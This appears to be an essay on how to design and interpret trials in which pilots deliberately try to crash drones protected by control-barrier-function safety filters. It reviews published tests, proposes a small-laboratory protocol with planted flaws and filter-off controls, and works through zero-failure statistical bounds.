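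Harms and colleagues state the starting condition that the Stanford theorem leaves out, but they do not model limits on how fast the drone can rotate or change its thrust, leaving that to future work. They identify one case in which the filter may have no permitted command, when an obstacle is directly above the drone, in line with its thrust. (The filter treats several obstacles as one, at a weighted average of their positions.) They argue that such states are vanishingly rare and that the drone can leave them at once by tilting. A real drone takes time to tilt, so a fast climb towards a branch would be a good test of this argument. The published account mentions attempts to crash into the trees and the ground, but no such climb.

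### Pilots with no reported order to crash

Singletary and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology, flew their racing drone inside a box with virtual walls. On the fastest flight, the pilot flew north towards a wall 40 m from the starting point and reached 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 m from the wall, tilting to nearly 90 degrees. The pilot tried to push it through, but it stopped 1.7 m short. If it was still at top speed when it started to brake, its average deceleration was about 31 m/s², more than three times the acceleration of gravity.

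In a second test, the pilot flew to 70 m and then sent no commands, to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell, reached 60 km/h, and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. The lower boundary was at 0.5 m. The test is useful for showing what happens when commands stop, but the pilot was not trying to defeat the filter.

The team also plotted four flights in which the drone repeatedly approached the boundary. The filter intervened two to four times in each flight, or 8 to 16 times in total, and the drone stayed inside the box every time. The backup controller never took over completely. Singletary and colleagues mention "a large number of flight tests" but give no total.

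They do not report telling the pilot to cause a failure. They say they wanted to let racing pilots push a drone to its limits without fear of crashing. The pilot did push against the boundary on the fastest flight, so the test falls somewhere between aggressive flying and a crash trial.

A virtual boundary lets a pilot fly at it at full speed without risking the drone, which helps explain why these flights were so much faster than anyone would attempt in a hallway. It also removes the hardest part of the problem, detecting the boundary, because the filter is given its exact location. An overshoot would appear only in the data. The drone's position came from the same combined GPS and inertial unit that supplied the filter, and the team reports no independent check. The horizontal test ended 0.12 m from the boundary in simulation and 1.7 m from it in flight. The pilot's commands differed from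 the simulated ones, so the comparison isn't exact, but a difference of that size would matter beside a real wall.

*Control-Barrier-Aided Teleoperation with Visual-Inertial SLAM for Safe MAV Navigation in Complex Environments* (Zhou, Papatheodorou and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter designed for non-expert pilots. The drone estimates its position from cameras and inertial sensors while building a map, and the filter treats any unmapped space as unsafe. This prevents a pilot from steering the drone into an unseen corner, which the Stanford filter might permit, but it also prevents the pilot from entering any space the drone hasn't mapped yet.

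Their simulated trials have the most complete figures of any test here. A human operator made nine flights, three in each of three virtual environments, covering 184 m in total. The operator's commands were unsafe at 411 time steps, with 11 to 88 per flight. The corrected commands were safe at every step. The smallest margin was 5 cm in eight of the flights and 9 cm in the other.

The figure of 411 is not a count of failed attempts to crash, because one long push against a wall can add dozens of time steps to the total, and a command to enter unmapped space counts as unsafe even if the space is empty.

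Zhou and colleagues flew a real 80-centimetre drone through four arrangements of obstacles. It flew over obstacles, through narrow passages, close to the ground and under a bridge without a collision. They conclude that the drone can navigate safely "despite arbitrary inputs" from the operator, but they do not report how many people flew it or that anyone was asked to cause a crash. In several of the published examples, the operator's commands run in or close to obstacles, as a careless pilot's might. The operator also commanded target positions, which give less direct control over speed than the accelerations commanded in the Stanford trial. The flights therefore tested only a small part of the range of inputs the filter accepts.

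### Swordsmen and reviewers

Stanford has also hosted demonstrations in which a person attacks the drone instead of flying it. In one, held for the opening of the Stanford Robotics Center in November 2024, the person used a sabre. According to *Drone Fencing with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the drone's ordinary controller tried to hover in the middle of the room, while a safety filter moved the drone away from the sabre and kept it inside a box. The filter's barrier function subtracts an allowance for closing speed from the distance to the sabre, so the drone retreats sooner from a fast thrust than from a slow one.

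An external motion-capture system tracked both the drone and the sabre, so the drone did not have to see the sabre itself. The filter ran 100 times a second. It treated the drone as a point that could change its velocity directly, and left the real acceleration to the flight controller. It protected the drone only from the tip of the sabre, not from a cut with the middle of the blade. It also did not account for attempts to cheat the tracking system, for instance by covering its markers. A fencer could also try to trap the drone against the side of its box, where the command to stay inside may conflict with the command to retreat. The designers do not report how many people tried, how many thrusts they made or whether any landed.

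Popular Science's *This Drone Dodges Swords* describes an earlier Stanford project in which Ross Allen and Marco Pavone's quadrotor dodged a fencer's blade. Their software planned a new path around the blade instead of filtering a pilot's commands. This system too depended on an external camera and computer, and the article does not report the number of attempts.

These demonstrations test the response to a moving obstacle, which none of the piloted trials above did. A drone that passes them may still have a filter that fails to stop a pilot from crashing it, because the nominal command in them was always to return to the middle of the room, which is harmless.

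Reviewers of consumer drones test commercial products, which laboratories rarely do. DC Rainmaker, a sports-technology review site, tested the new all-round obstacle avoidance on DJI's Mavic 3 by comparing it with the Skydio 2, a drone known for avoiding trees while following a person. The site published the comparison as a video. The accompanying article does not list the number of runs, the speeds, the obstacles or the collisions, so it is of little use as a record of a trial.

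The review and its comments describe real crashes that nobody was trying to cause. The reviewer writes that earlier DJI drones flew into trees and signs while tracking him. A reader adds that a Skydio 2 hit a billboard while filming him on a bicycle at an outdoor velodrome, and that the company refused a warranty claim because of the lighting conditions. One comment under a review is weak evidence of how often this happens. But in these cases the drone's own software chose the route, and a piloted trial would not test how it does that.

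### Did any pilot succeed?

None of the piloted drone flights described here ended with the pilot causing a collision. The closest a pilot came to succeeding was in the F-16 test described earlier, where the pilot slightly exceeded the filter's load limit. However, the teams published little about the attempts. The comparison below starts with the best-documented tests.

| Test | What the person was trying to do | Attempts reported | Top speed reported | Closest approach reported |
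|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletary and colleagues, racing drone | Fly up to a virtual boundary, and on one flight push through it | 2 to 4 in each of four flights, plus two highlighted tests | 104 km/h | 1.7 m on the fastest flight |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulation | Steer from place to place | Nine flights | None | 5 cm |
| Harms and colleagues, forest | Hit trees and the ground | One flight, with four moments highlighted | None | No closer than 0.5 m to the centre of an occupied cube |
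| Chen and colleagues, three scenes | Hit obstacles | "Repeatedly", with no number | None | 1 to 4 mm past the filter's limit |
| Misyats and colleagues, hallway | Hit obstacles | One flight, with no number of attempts | None | Barrier briefly negative |
| Zhou and colleagues, real flights | Steer from place to place | Four arrangements of obstacles | None | None |
| *Drone Fencing with Control Barrier Functions* | Reach the drone with a sabre | None | None | None |
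| DC Rainmaker, article | Test obstacle avoidance | None | None | None |

The three tests with a clear intention to crash are in the middle of the table, and none has a reported speed. The best-documented real flights had no solid obstacle.

Publication habits also favour trials in which the drone survives. If a pilot makes the drone crash, the engineers will normally fix the fault and fly again, and the paper will describe the later flight. This is sensible engineering, but readers need to know how many attacks came before the reported one and whether the team changed the software in between. None of the three teams gives that history.

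A scripted attack on another NTNU filter gives some idea of what a short trial can miss. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) describes a filter in which a neural network computes the barrier function from laser measurements. The researchers placed a simulated drone in a walled area with 3, 5 or 10 pillars and commanded a constant acceleration of 2 m/s² in one direction. Without the filter, the drone would have crashed every time. They ran 1,000 flights for each combination of pillar count, sensor noise and delay.

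The filter prevented a collision in 95.0% to 99.7% of flights. The worst result, equivalent to 50 crashes in 1,000 flights, came with three pillars, sensor noise of 2 cm and a delay of 0.1 seconds. With ten pillars and the same noise and delay, there were 17 crashes. The researchers do not explain why the emptier space was more dangerous, but the drone may have had more room to build up speed. The attack required no skill because the script never changed its command or searched for a weak point.

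The team then flew a real drone down an obstacle-filled hallway with the same constant command. On that flight, the filter steered the drone past the obstacles without a collision and stopped it in front of the last one.

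## How should such a trial be designed?

A drone can survive a crash trial because its safety filter worked or because the pilot attacked it poorly. The published trials give too little detail to tell which. A better trial would make the pilot as dangerous as possible and measure how dangerous the pilot was.

### Who flies

A skilled pilot can put the drone into a chosen state, such as leaning forward at full speed into a narrowing gap, and then repeat the run with small changes. A timid pilot would never find a fault like the delay in the earlier wall example. Novices are also worth including, because they combine stick movements that experienced pilots have learned to avoid. The engineers who built the filter know its weak points but have little reason to want it to fail, so they are more useful briefing the pilots than flying.

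The number of pilots matters separately from the number of attempts, because people repeat their own habits. Suppose one person in nine would think of a particular attack. The chance that nobody in the group thinks of it is 55% with five pilots, 31% with ten, and 9% with twenty. Giving the same five pilots more flights helps little if none of them has the idea.

### Do volunteers really try?

An experiment at Washington State University comes closest to directly testing how instructions affect pilots. Scott, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *On the Ability to Provide Demonstrations on a UAS*, had 90 people fly a Parrot AR Drone 2.0, a small consumer quadrotor, around an indoor course about 5 m long. The researchers told half of them that the drone was an expensive piece of research equipment and that they should try not to damage it. They told the other half that it was a cheap toy and that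 they expected some to break. Both descriptions were true of the $300 drone, which the laboratory used for research and teaching. Both groups had to finish the course as quickly as possible without hitting anything.

The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in speed or number of errors, although they had expected the "toy" group to fly faster and make more errors. On the second of three flights, which they used for the comparison, the median time was 31.5 seconds for the "expensive" group and 30.7 seconds for the "toy" group, a difference well within chance (p = 0.5). With 77 people in the comparison after outliers were removed, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few seconds, but it rules out a large one.

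Nobody in this experiment was ordered to crash, so it doesn't measure how people respond to such an order. It does show that telling people what the drone is worth may not change how they fly. A team that tells volunteers "don't worry, it's only a toy" can't assume that they'll fly recklessly. Some of these participants forgot how to work the controls between the practice and the test, and others worried about damage whatever they had been told.

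Participants' times varied more with their personal traits than with the briefing they received. Those who said the drone made them nervous took 35.9 seconds, while calm participants took 28.4. People under 30 took 24.3 seconds and older people 35.1, and those who played video games for more than three hours a week were about nine seconds faster than the rest. None of these traits predicted crashes, but all of them are easy to ask about when recruiting pilots who will fly fast.

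Rea and Young (2023), in *It's not what you think*, found much the same with a wheeled telepresence robot. They gave participants data sheets describing three robots as safe, unsafe or something in between, though all three were the same machine. The sheets changed people's opinions of the robot's speed and safety, but participants averaged 5.8 collisions with the "safe" robot and 6.0 with the "unsafe" one. Before the analysis, the researchers removed several participants who made no effort to avoid obstacles, including two who laughed and pushed things around, apparently on purpose, but a crash trial needs more participants like these.

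The team should therefore tell the pilot outright to crash the drone, and check from the flight data whether the pilot tried. The nominal command is the best record of this because the filter changes the drone's movement but not the pilot's stick input. The log shows how often and for how long the pilot held the stick fully forward towards an obstacle.

### Reward and knowledge

Scott and colleagues paid people with entry to a lottery whose prizes did not depend on how they flew. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary flying, but it gives pilots no reason to keep attacking a drone that keeps escaping. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020), each extra round carried a 2% risk of a crash, and a crash cost the participant the drone's whole value. The designers chose this penalty to stop people from flying as many rounds as they could. A crash trial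 needs the opposite incentive, so the pilot should lose nothing when the drone breaks and should earn a bonus for breaking it. A flat bonus for every crash encourages pilots to repeat one trick, so it helps to pay more for a new method.

What pilots know about the software determines which attacks they think of. Someone who has heard only that the drone "avoids obstacles" will probably fly at a wall, while someone who knows that the filter treats unmapped space as free will aim for the gaps in its map. A trial with uninformed pilots therefore shows more about accidents and misuse, and one with informed pilots shows more about the filter's limits. A team can study both by having the same pilots fly before and after they read a description of the filter.

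### Practice, speed and surroundings

Practice improves pilots' control and also changes what they do. Many of Scott and colleagues' participants crashed or made errors on their first flight, but by the third flight the times had converged. Without practice, a volunteer told to crash might hit a wall by accident when the filter was off, then fail to aim a fast run when it was on.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), a learned assistant helped people land a drone. As participants came to trust it, they flew faster, descended more aggressively and described themselves as "reckless". Five assisted landings failed, four of them among the final four landings. The participants were trying to succeed, but the pattern suggests that a trial with only a few attempts per pilot may end before anyone is confident enough to fly boldly and find a fault.

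A speed limit can hide a fault completely, and the size of the room limits speed even if the software doesn't. Suppose the drone in the wall example can both accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². It needs 2.5 m to reach 5 m/s, and the filter then brakes 2.8 m from the wall, so the pilot needs 5.3 m of clear space. In a 4-metre run the drone can't exceed 4.3 m/s. To test it at 8 m/s, the team needs just over 13 m.

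The surroundings determine which faults can appear. Berry (1985), *In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll*, reported tests in which NASA added delays of 20 to 200 milliseconds between the pilot's stick and the controls of an F-8 fighter. Four pilots made 170 evaluations over 16 flights. In calm air, a delay in roll barely affected the ratings for ordinary landings on a wide runway but made close formation flying much harder. In a gusty landing, an added 60 milliseconds delayed the pilot's corrections enough to start the aircraft rocking from side to side. A crash trial in an empty room with one flat wall is like the ordinary landing. Narrow gaps, overhanging beams, thin poles and moving air give faults more chances to appear.

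Finally, pilots should be free to change tactics between attempts. A fixed script makes flights easier to compare, but a human pilot's main advantage over a script is being able to notice that the drone hesitated near a corner and go back there. Changing tactics this way means the attempts are no longer independent, which complicates any calculation based on their number. The software must stay the same throughout, because flights before and after a correction would test different versions of the drone.

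### Two controls

A crash trial needs one kind of comparison flight to test whether the pilot can cause a crash at all, and another to test whether the pilot would find a flaw in the filter if there were one.

One control is to have the pilot fly with the filter off, in the same room and with the same speed limit. If the pilot still doesn't hit anything, the flights with the filter on can't show whether the filter works, because something else kept the drone safe. The radio may have been slow, the speed limit too low or the pilot too careful. The scripted attack in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* included this control, but none of the piloted trials described earlier reported one.

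However, hitting a wall with no filter is easy, so passing this control doesn't show that the pilot would discover a subtle fault. To test that, the team has to plant one and see whether the pilot finds it. The share of such flights that end in a crash estimates the trial's detection probability, the chance that it would reveal a given fault if the fault were present. The next section calculates how much this adds to the evidence.

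Added delay is a convenient flaw because its effect is easy to predict. In the wall example, the drone crashes if it flies more than the filter's 0.3 m margin during the delay, so any approach speed above 0.3 m divided by the delay ends in a crash.

| Added delay | Speed needed to cause a crash | Result at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | above 6 m/s | stops 5 cm short |
| 0.1 s | above 3 m/s | hits the wall at 1.4 m/s |
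| 0.2 s | above 1.5 m/s | hits the wall at 2.6 m/s |

If the drone's top speed is 5 m/s, nobody can find the 0.05-second delay by flying at this wall, so missing it is not evidence about the pilots. Even a slow pilot should find the 0.2-second delay. The 0.1-second delay is the most informative because it separates pilots who fly fast from those who don't. Using delays of more than one size shows how small a flaw the trial could detect.

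NASA ran a comparison of this kind in a large motion simulator, although for a different purpose. *Boundary Avoidance Tracking for Instigating Pilot Induced Oscillations*, by Craun, Acosta and colleagues, describes an attempt to provoke a dangerous oscillation in which the pilot's corrections lag behind the aircraft's motion and make it worse. Seven test pilots had to keep the aircraft's nose inside a moving box on a display while the box shrank by a quarter every 30 seconds. In some runs, the researchers cut the maximum speed of the control surfaces from 100 to 40 degrees a second. Across 121 runs, oscillations occurred in 91% of cases with the slowed control surfaces and 42% with the normal ones.

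The task could clearly expose the weakness, but the normal aircraft also oscillated often, so no one could have identified which aircraft was flying from a single oscillation. For the same reason, a crash trial needs flights with the unchanged filter.

Pilots should not know which flights contain the flaw. Berry's pilots chose the delay themselves, usually working up from zero to the maximum. He argued that they stayed objective because their ratings agreed closely, but acknowledged the risk of bias. The risk is greater in a crash trial, because a pilot who knows the filter is broken will try harder to cause a crash, and the team will overestimate how readily the same pilot would find an unknown flaw. Randomizing the order of flights prevents this by keeping pilots from knowing before take-off whether the filter is off, though they will soon notice in the air.

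The trial's designers must also check that the flaw makes the drone less safe. Sensor noise, a seemingly obvious choice, improved the filter's success rate in the simulations for *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*. The software took the shortest distance in each group of laser measurements, so random errors made obstacles look closer than they were, and the drone kept further away. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) shows a way to plant faults of different strengths. In a simulation of a humanoid robot, the researchers altered the distances just before each safety filter used them, either by adding noise or by supplying data up to ten time steps old. The robot and its surroundings stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the fault.

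### Protection and realism

Participants in a crash trial try to hit things with a drone whose propellers are spinning, and the control flights remove or weaken the software that would stop them. Every protective measure also changes the test. A recent experiment with pedestrians shows that this change can be large.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, asked 27 people to cross the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times each. Most such vehicles always give way, but this one used a model from game theory to decide when to slow down or keep going, so that pedestrians couldn't be sure it would yield. Its ordinary obstacle avoidance ignored pedestrians, because it would otherwise have stopped the vehicle. To compensate, the researchers limited its speed to 0.2 m/s, and an experimenter on board held down a switch that cut the power when released.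 To slow the pedestrians to match, they made them put one foot in every tile, which cut walking speed by a factor of about 3.5.

The vehicle hit nobody. The experimenter made three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the person on the switch and would not have behaved so aggressively without it. If these were three different people, they made up one in nine participants, the proportion used in the calculation above.

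The protection probably influenced the others too. Soni and Fox estimated from when people gave way that they valued avoiding a clash with the vehicle at about three seconds of their time. The researchers would have expected a figure in the millions for a real collision in traffic. They suggest that the low speed, the experimenter's presence and the model's inability to distinguish an actual collision from an uncomfortably close pass may explain part of the gap. They describe the experiment as an example of a general trade-off between realism and safety.

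Protection that makes people feel safe is an advantage in a crash trial because pilots need to be bold, even though boldness spoiled the realism of the pedestrian study. Craun and colleagues point out that pilots in simulators tend to control the aircraft less forcefully because nothing is at stake, but those pilots are trying to stay out of trouble. Pilots trying to cause a crash do not have that reason to relax, as long as there is a reward.

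Flying slowly seriously weakens a crash trial, so it is better to fly fast and keep people out of the way. The pilot can stand behind a net, and the obstacles can be made of foam. Scott and colleagues used foam tubes, a hula hoop and a single drone, which survived more than two hours of flight with 90 participants. Using a light drone helps more than flying slowly. At 5 m/s, a 250-gram drone carries about 3 joules of kinetic energy, while a 2.58 kg drone, the weight of the one NTNU flew in the forest, carries about 32.

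Soft obstacles made of plain white foam may be nearly invisible to a camera that relies on surface texture, so the team should check that the drone's sensors detect them. Propeller guards add weight and drag, so the team should leave them on in every condition. Simulating attacks first, as the HIFuzz method discussed later does, reduces damage to hardware but tests only the faults that the simulator reproduces.

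Someone also has to hold an emergency switch. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a human pilot took over a quadrotor when a crash was imminent, and the learning algorithm counted each intervention as a collision. That is a sensible scoring rule, but the score depends on how nervous the operator is, because a filter that brakes at the last moment looks alarming even when it works. If the switch is there to protect people and the net already does that, the operator can usually let the flight finish.

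Pilots should give written consent, and the form should tell them that the safety software will be off or faulty on some flights. With an ethics board's approval, Rea and Young deceived their participants about which robot they were driving and explained this afterwards. Soni and Fox avoided deception. A crash trial can keep the order of the flights secret without hiding that some are dangerous. Pilots must be free to leave without losing their basic pay, and the laboratory should pay for all damage.

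### Why effort has to be reported

A finding that nobody could crash the drone means little unless the reader knows how much effort people put into trying. Computer security offers a good model, the Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) programme, a bug bounty run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In a bug bounty, the owner of a system invites outsiders to attack it and pays for successful attacks. FETT's targets were experimental processors with built-in defences against attacks through software.

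DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 security researchers spent over 13,000 hours attacking the defences between July and October 2020. They found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three of high severity, or about one for every 1,300 hours of work. Each researcher spent about 22 hours on average. Without the figures for effort, readers couldn't have told whether finding only ten vulnerabilities reflected strong defences or little testing.

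The programme is a good model in other ways. DARPA gave the researchers deliberately vulnerable applications to exploit, but most of the successful reports came from a more open challenge. In that challenge, researchers could write any application they liked to defeat the processors' security claims, which supports letting drone pilots invent their own attacks. Most of the critical flaws arose where the hardware, its firmware and the operating system interacted, which supports testing the whole drone instead of the filter alone. The researchers also checked the repairs. According to DARPA's 2021 release, there were four confirmed fixes during the competition, but its programme website gives three.

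A small laboratory can't match the 13,000 hours of attacks on a processor running in the cloud, partly because a drone may need repairs after each attempt. But any laboratory can publish the number of people, hours and attempts, and the speeds they reached. If it has made only one flight, it can say so. For example, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes one successful quadrotor run among five moving obstacles as a demonstration, not a statistical comparison.

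### A protocol for a small laboratory

The following plan needs about 15 hours of pilot time. Its delays and distances suit the drone in the wall example, with a speed limit of 5 m/s, so a laboratory with a different drone should recalculate them.

The trial should take place in a netted space at least 10 m long, with the pilot outside the net and able to see the drone clearly. The space should contain a foam wall, two foam columns with a narrow gap between them, an overhead beam, and one obstacle hidden from the drone's camera at the take-off point. Researchers should move the obstacles between sessions. They should have three identical drones of about 250 grams with propeller guards.

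Pilots. Recruit six people who did not work on the filter: four with racing or other fast-flying experience, and two novices. Pay each an hourly fee, a small bonus for every flight that ends in contact, and a larger one the first time a new method works. Give them all the same printed instruction, and answer questions only by pointing to it:

> Your task is to make the drone hit an obstacle, the floor or the net. You may move the sticks in any way you like. On some flights the safety software will be off or faulty, and we won't tell you which. You will not have to pay for damage. If the safety operator tells you to stop, stop at once.

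After 20 minutes of practice, each pilot makes 30 flights of up to a minute in two sessions of 15. Before the second session, the pilot reads a plain description of the filter, including its margin, how it builds its map and any weakness the engineers suspect. A computer puts the flights in random order within each session, and the person who scores the videos doesn't see that order.

| Condition | Flights per pilot | Total | Purpose |
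|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on, unchanged | 18 | 108 | Look for unknown flaws |
| Filter on, 0.1 s delay added | 3 | 18 | See whether pilots find a moderate flaw |
| Filter on, 0.2 s delay added | 3 | 18 | See whether pilots find a large flaw |
| Filter off | 6 | 36 | See whether pilots can cause a crash |

A pilot who makes contact on fewer than five of the six filter-off flights has not shown enough ability or effort. Researchers should report that pilot's crash-free flights separately, but still count in full any crash by that pilot with the unchanged filter.

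The main measure of failure should be contact with an obstacle, the net or the floor, except in a commanded landing, as recorded by an outside camera. The trial should separately record three other events: coming within a preset safety margin, losing control for more than two seconds, and making an emergency stop. The main result should count emergency stops as failures, and the report should also give the total without them.

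The filter's own barrier value should not be the main measure, because it can drop below zero without a collision. This happened in the forest flight by Harms and colleagues. It also happened on a delivery robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, because the designers had built in a physical buffer.

The team should fly all 180 flights unless a person is in danger or the last drone is beyond repair. A team that instead flies until it has 50 crash-free flights in a row will eventually get them from almost any drone. Even a drone that crashes on 2% of its flights has a 36% chance of completing its first 50 without a crash. If the unchanged filter fails to prevent a crash, the pilot should have up to five attempts to repeat it. The team should record those flights separately, then carry on with the plan. It should not change the software until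 the trial ends. After repairing the software, the team should start a new trial, invite the pilot who found the fault to try to crash the drone again, and publish both sets of results.

Logging. Before the first flight, record the software version, the filter's settings, the drone's weight, the speed limit, and each pilot's experience and connection to the team. During every flight, including practice and aborted ones, record:

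- the nominal command, the command that left the filter, and the delay between the filter's output and the motors' response
- the state estimate, the barrier value, and every moment when the filter found no permitted command
- the drone's true position and speed from motion capture, with video from at least two sides
- the speed towards the nearest obstacle when the filter first intervened, and the closest approach afterwards
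- the battery voltage and any damage or replaced parts

After each flight, experimenters should ask the pilot what the plan was and write down the answer before anyone reveals the condition. The logs can show that a drone climbed steeply beside a column, but only the pilot can say whether the climb was a deliberate attempt to hit the overhead beam or a mistake at the controls.

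## What does it prove if nobody manages a crash?

A single crash proves that the drone can fail, however many clean flights came before it. A trial without a crash only puts an upper limit on how easily these pilots, flying this way in this room, could make the drone fail. That limit can be very loose. For example, a drone that crashes in more than half of attempts could still get through three of them without crashing.

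### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of ending in a crash, and no attempt affects the next. The chance of n clean attempts in a row is then

(1 − p)^n

A drone that crashes on half of all attempts would survive three of them one time in eight, which is too often to rule such a drone out. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%. They reject any value of p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

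p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the crash rate after n attempts without a crash.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With about 30 or more attempts, the upper bound on the crash rate is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, so halving it takes twice as many flights. One crash in 300 attempts would raise the bound only from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The crash would be far more useful for what engineers could learn by looking for its cause.

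The bound means that if the crash rate were higher, a trial with no crashes would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower. Finding the probability that this particular drone has a flaw requires a different calculation, which includes an estimate of how likely a flaw was before the trial.

### When the bound does not apply

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, use the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where p is the chance that a program fails on a single input. They assume that p is constant and warn that the problem is even harder if it isn't. In a crash trial, p almost certainly changes, because pilots learn. If a pilot makes 30 clean flights but dares to fly at full speed only on the last ten, those ten are the only evidence about full-speed attacks. The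 bound for those attacks is 26%, compared with 9.5% for all 30 flights.

Attempts by one pilot also resemble each other. The cautious pilot in the earlier wall example flew at the wall a hundred times at 2 m/s, and the drone always stopped safely. The formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the crash rate, yet the same drone would hit the wall every time at 5 m/s. The bound applies only to more flights at 2 m/s.

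Differences between pilots cause a similar error. Suppose one person in nine would think of a successful attack, as in the previous section, and would then crash the drone on half of all flights. The average crash rate across all pilots is 5.6% per flight. In the trial proposed in that section, six pilots each make 18 flights with the unchanged filter, for a total of 108. The drone would survive almost half of such trials without a crash, because there is a 49% chance that none of the six pilots thinks of the attack. If the flights were independent, a drone with the same average crash rate would survive only about one trial in 480. After a trial with no crashes, the formula would give an upper bound of 2.7%, less than half the true rate.

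The result therefore depends on what the team counts. The same crash-free trial could support any of these bounds, assuming for the first row that a pilot makes ten runs at obstacles in each flight:

| Unit | Number | 95% upper bound | What the bound would limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1,080 | 0.3% | The chance that another such run ends in a crash |
| Flight | 108 | 2.7% | The chance that another such flight ends in a crash |
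| Pilot | 6 | 39% | The share of similar pilots who would cause a crash in 18 flights |
| Building | 1 | 95% | The share of similar buildings where such a team would cause a crash |

Readers who want to know whether a new pilot could crash the drone should look at the row for pilots, and those who plan to fly it in other buildings should look at the last row. Counting runs gives the most impressive figure but is the hardest to justify, since ten runs in one flight share a pilot, a battery and a map. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' three scenes, which give a bound of 63% if each scene counts as one trial.

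Even the bounds for pilots and buildings assume that the trial used a fair sample of each. Six friends from the same racing club are not a random sample of drone pilots. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making every claim of dependability explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For a crash trial, this means stating the unit, the kind of pilot and the range of speeds next to the percentage.

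### From attack to ordinary use

The crash rate in a trial where pilots try to crash a drone isn't the rate in ordinary use, even if none of them succeeds. The rate depends on the drone's operational profile, which is the mix of situations and commands it meets and how often each occurs. Pilots trying to crash it produce a different mix from ordinary use.

There is one way to convert between the two. Divide flying into situations, such as fast runs at walls, narrow gaps and slow flight near furniture. Let aᵢ be the share of trial flights in situation i, oᵢ its share in ordinary use, and pᵢ the chance of a crash there, which for now is the same in both. The rate in use is the sum of all the oᵢpᵢ, and the rate in the trial is the sum of all the aᵢpᵢ. If a number k exists such that oᵢ ≤ k·aᵢ for every situation, then

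rate in use ≤ k × rate in the trial

Suppose slow flight near furniture makes up 50% of ordinary use but only 10% of the trial, and no other situation has a larger ratio. Then k is 5, and a bound of 2.7% for the trial becomes about 14% for ordinary use. If ordinary use includes a situation that the pilots never created, no value of k is large enough and the trial gives no bound. k cannot be less than 1, because the shares add up to 100% in both ordinary use and the trial, so this argument can never show that ordinary use is safer than the trial.

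To show that, the team has to argue that attacks are harder on the drone than ordinary flying in every respect that matters. This is sometimes reasonable. Given the delay in the wall example, flying faster always makes the outcome worse, so a drone that stops safely from 5 m/s will also stop safely from 2 m/s. Bridge builders reason similarly when they test a bridge with more than the weight of normal traffic.

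Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this reasoning seldom works for software. It requires a recognisable kind of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, but software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events, and a gentle combination can be worse than a violent one. They regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to help find bugs, not to measure dependability.

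Real drones have faults of this kind. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, describe small quadcopters controlled by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. On one aircraft, the altitude estimate drifted while the drone waited on the ground with its motors armed, and the error carried over into the flight. On another, nearby electronics heated the barometer. Air from the propellers cooled it at take-off, which the software misread as a climb, so the drone descended to correct it while every altitude display stayed steady. A pilot trying to crash the drone quickly might take off at once, before the altitude estimate had time to drift. A delivery driver who arms the drone and then looks for a parcel would give it that time.

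### How likely was the trial to find a flaw?

A different calculation starts from the flaw instead of the flights. Let π be the probability, before the trial, that the drone has a flaw that could cause a crash. Let d be the trial's detection probability for that flaw. Assume that a drone without the flaw never crashes in the trial. After a trial with no crash, the probability of a flaw is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

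This is Bayes' rule. If 200 of 1,000 drone designs have a flaw, π is 20%. A trial that finds the flaw half the time catches 100 of them, leaving 900 designs with a clean record, of which 100, or about 11%, are flawed. A trial that finds the flaw one time in twenty catches only ten, leaving 990 designs with a clean record, of which 190, or about 19%, are flawed.

| Detection probability | Probability of a flaw before the trial | After no crash |
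|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 96% | 20% | 1.0% |

Both trials in the example would have the same result, "nobody could crash it", but the designers would learn almost nothing from the one with a 5% detection probability. The formula doesn't include the number of flights, so more flights help only if they raise the detection probability, d. A hundred more slow runs at the same wall may not raise it at all.

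The planted flaws recommended in the previous section can be used to estimate d. If pilots crash on 5% of flights with a planted delay, then 30 independent flights would reveal that delay about 79% of the time. But if all those crashes come from one talented pilot, the flights are not independent, and d is closer to the chance of having such a person in the team.

The estimate also holds only for flaws about as hard to find as the planted one. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance of a delay, which the trial would find nine times in ten, and a 10% chance of a gap in the map that these pilots would never find. Assume that no drone has both. A clean trial reduces the chance of the delay to about 1% but raises the chance of the map gap from 10% to about 11%, because it rules out most drones with the delay but none with the gap. A team that plants only delays would calculate a high d and would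 not learn that its pilots miss map gaps.

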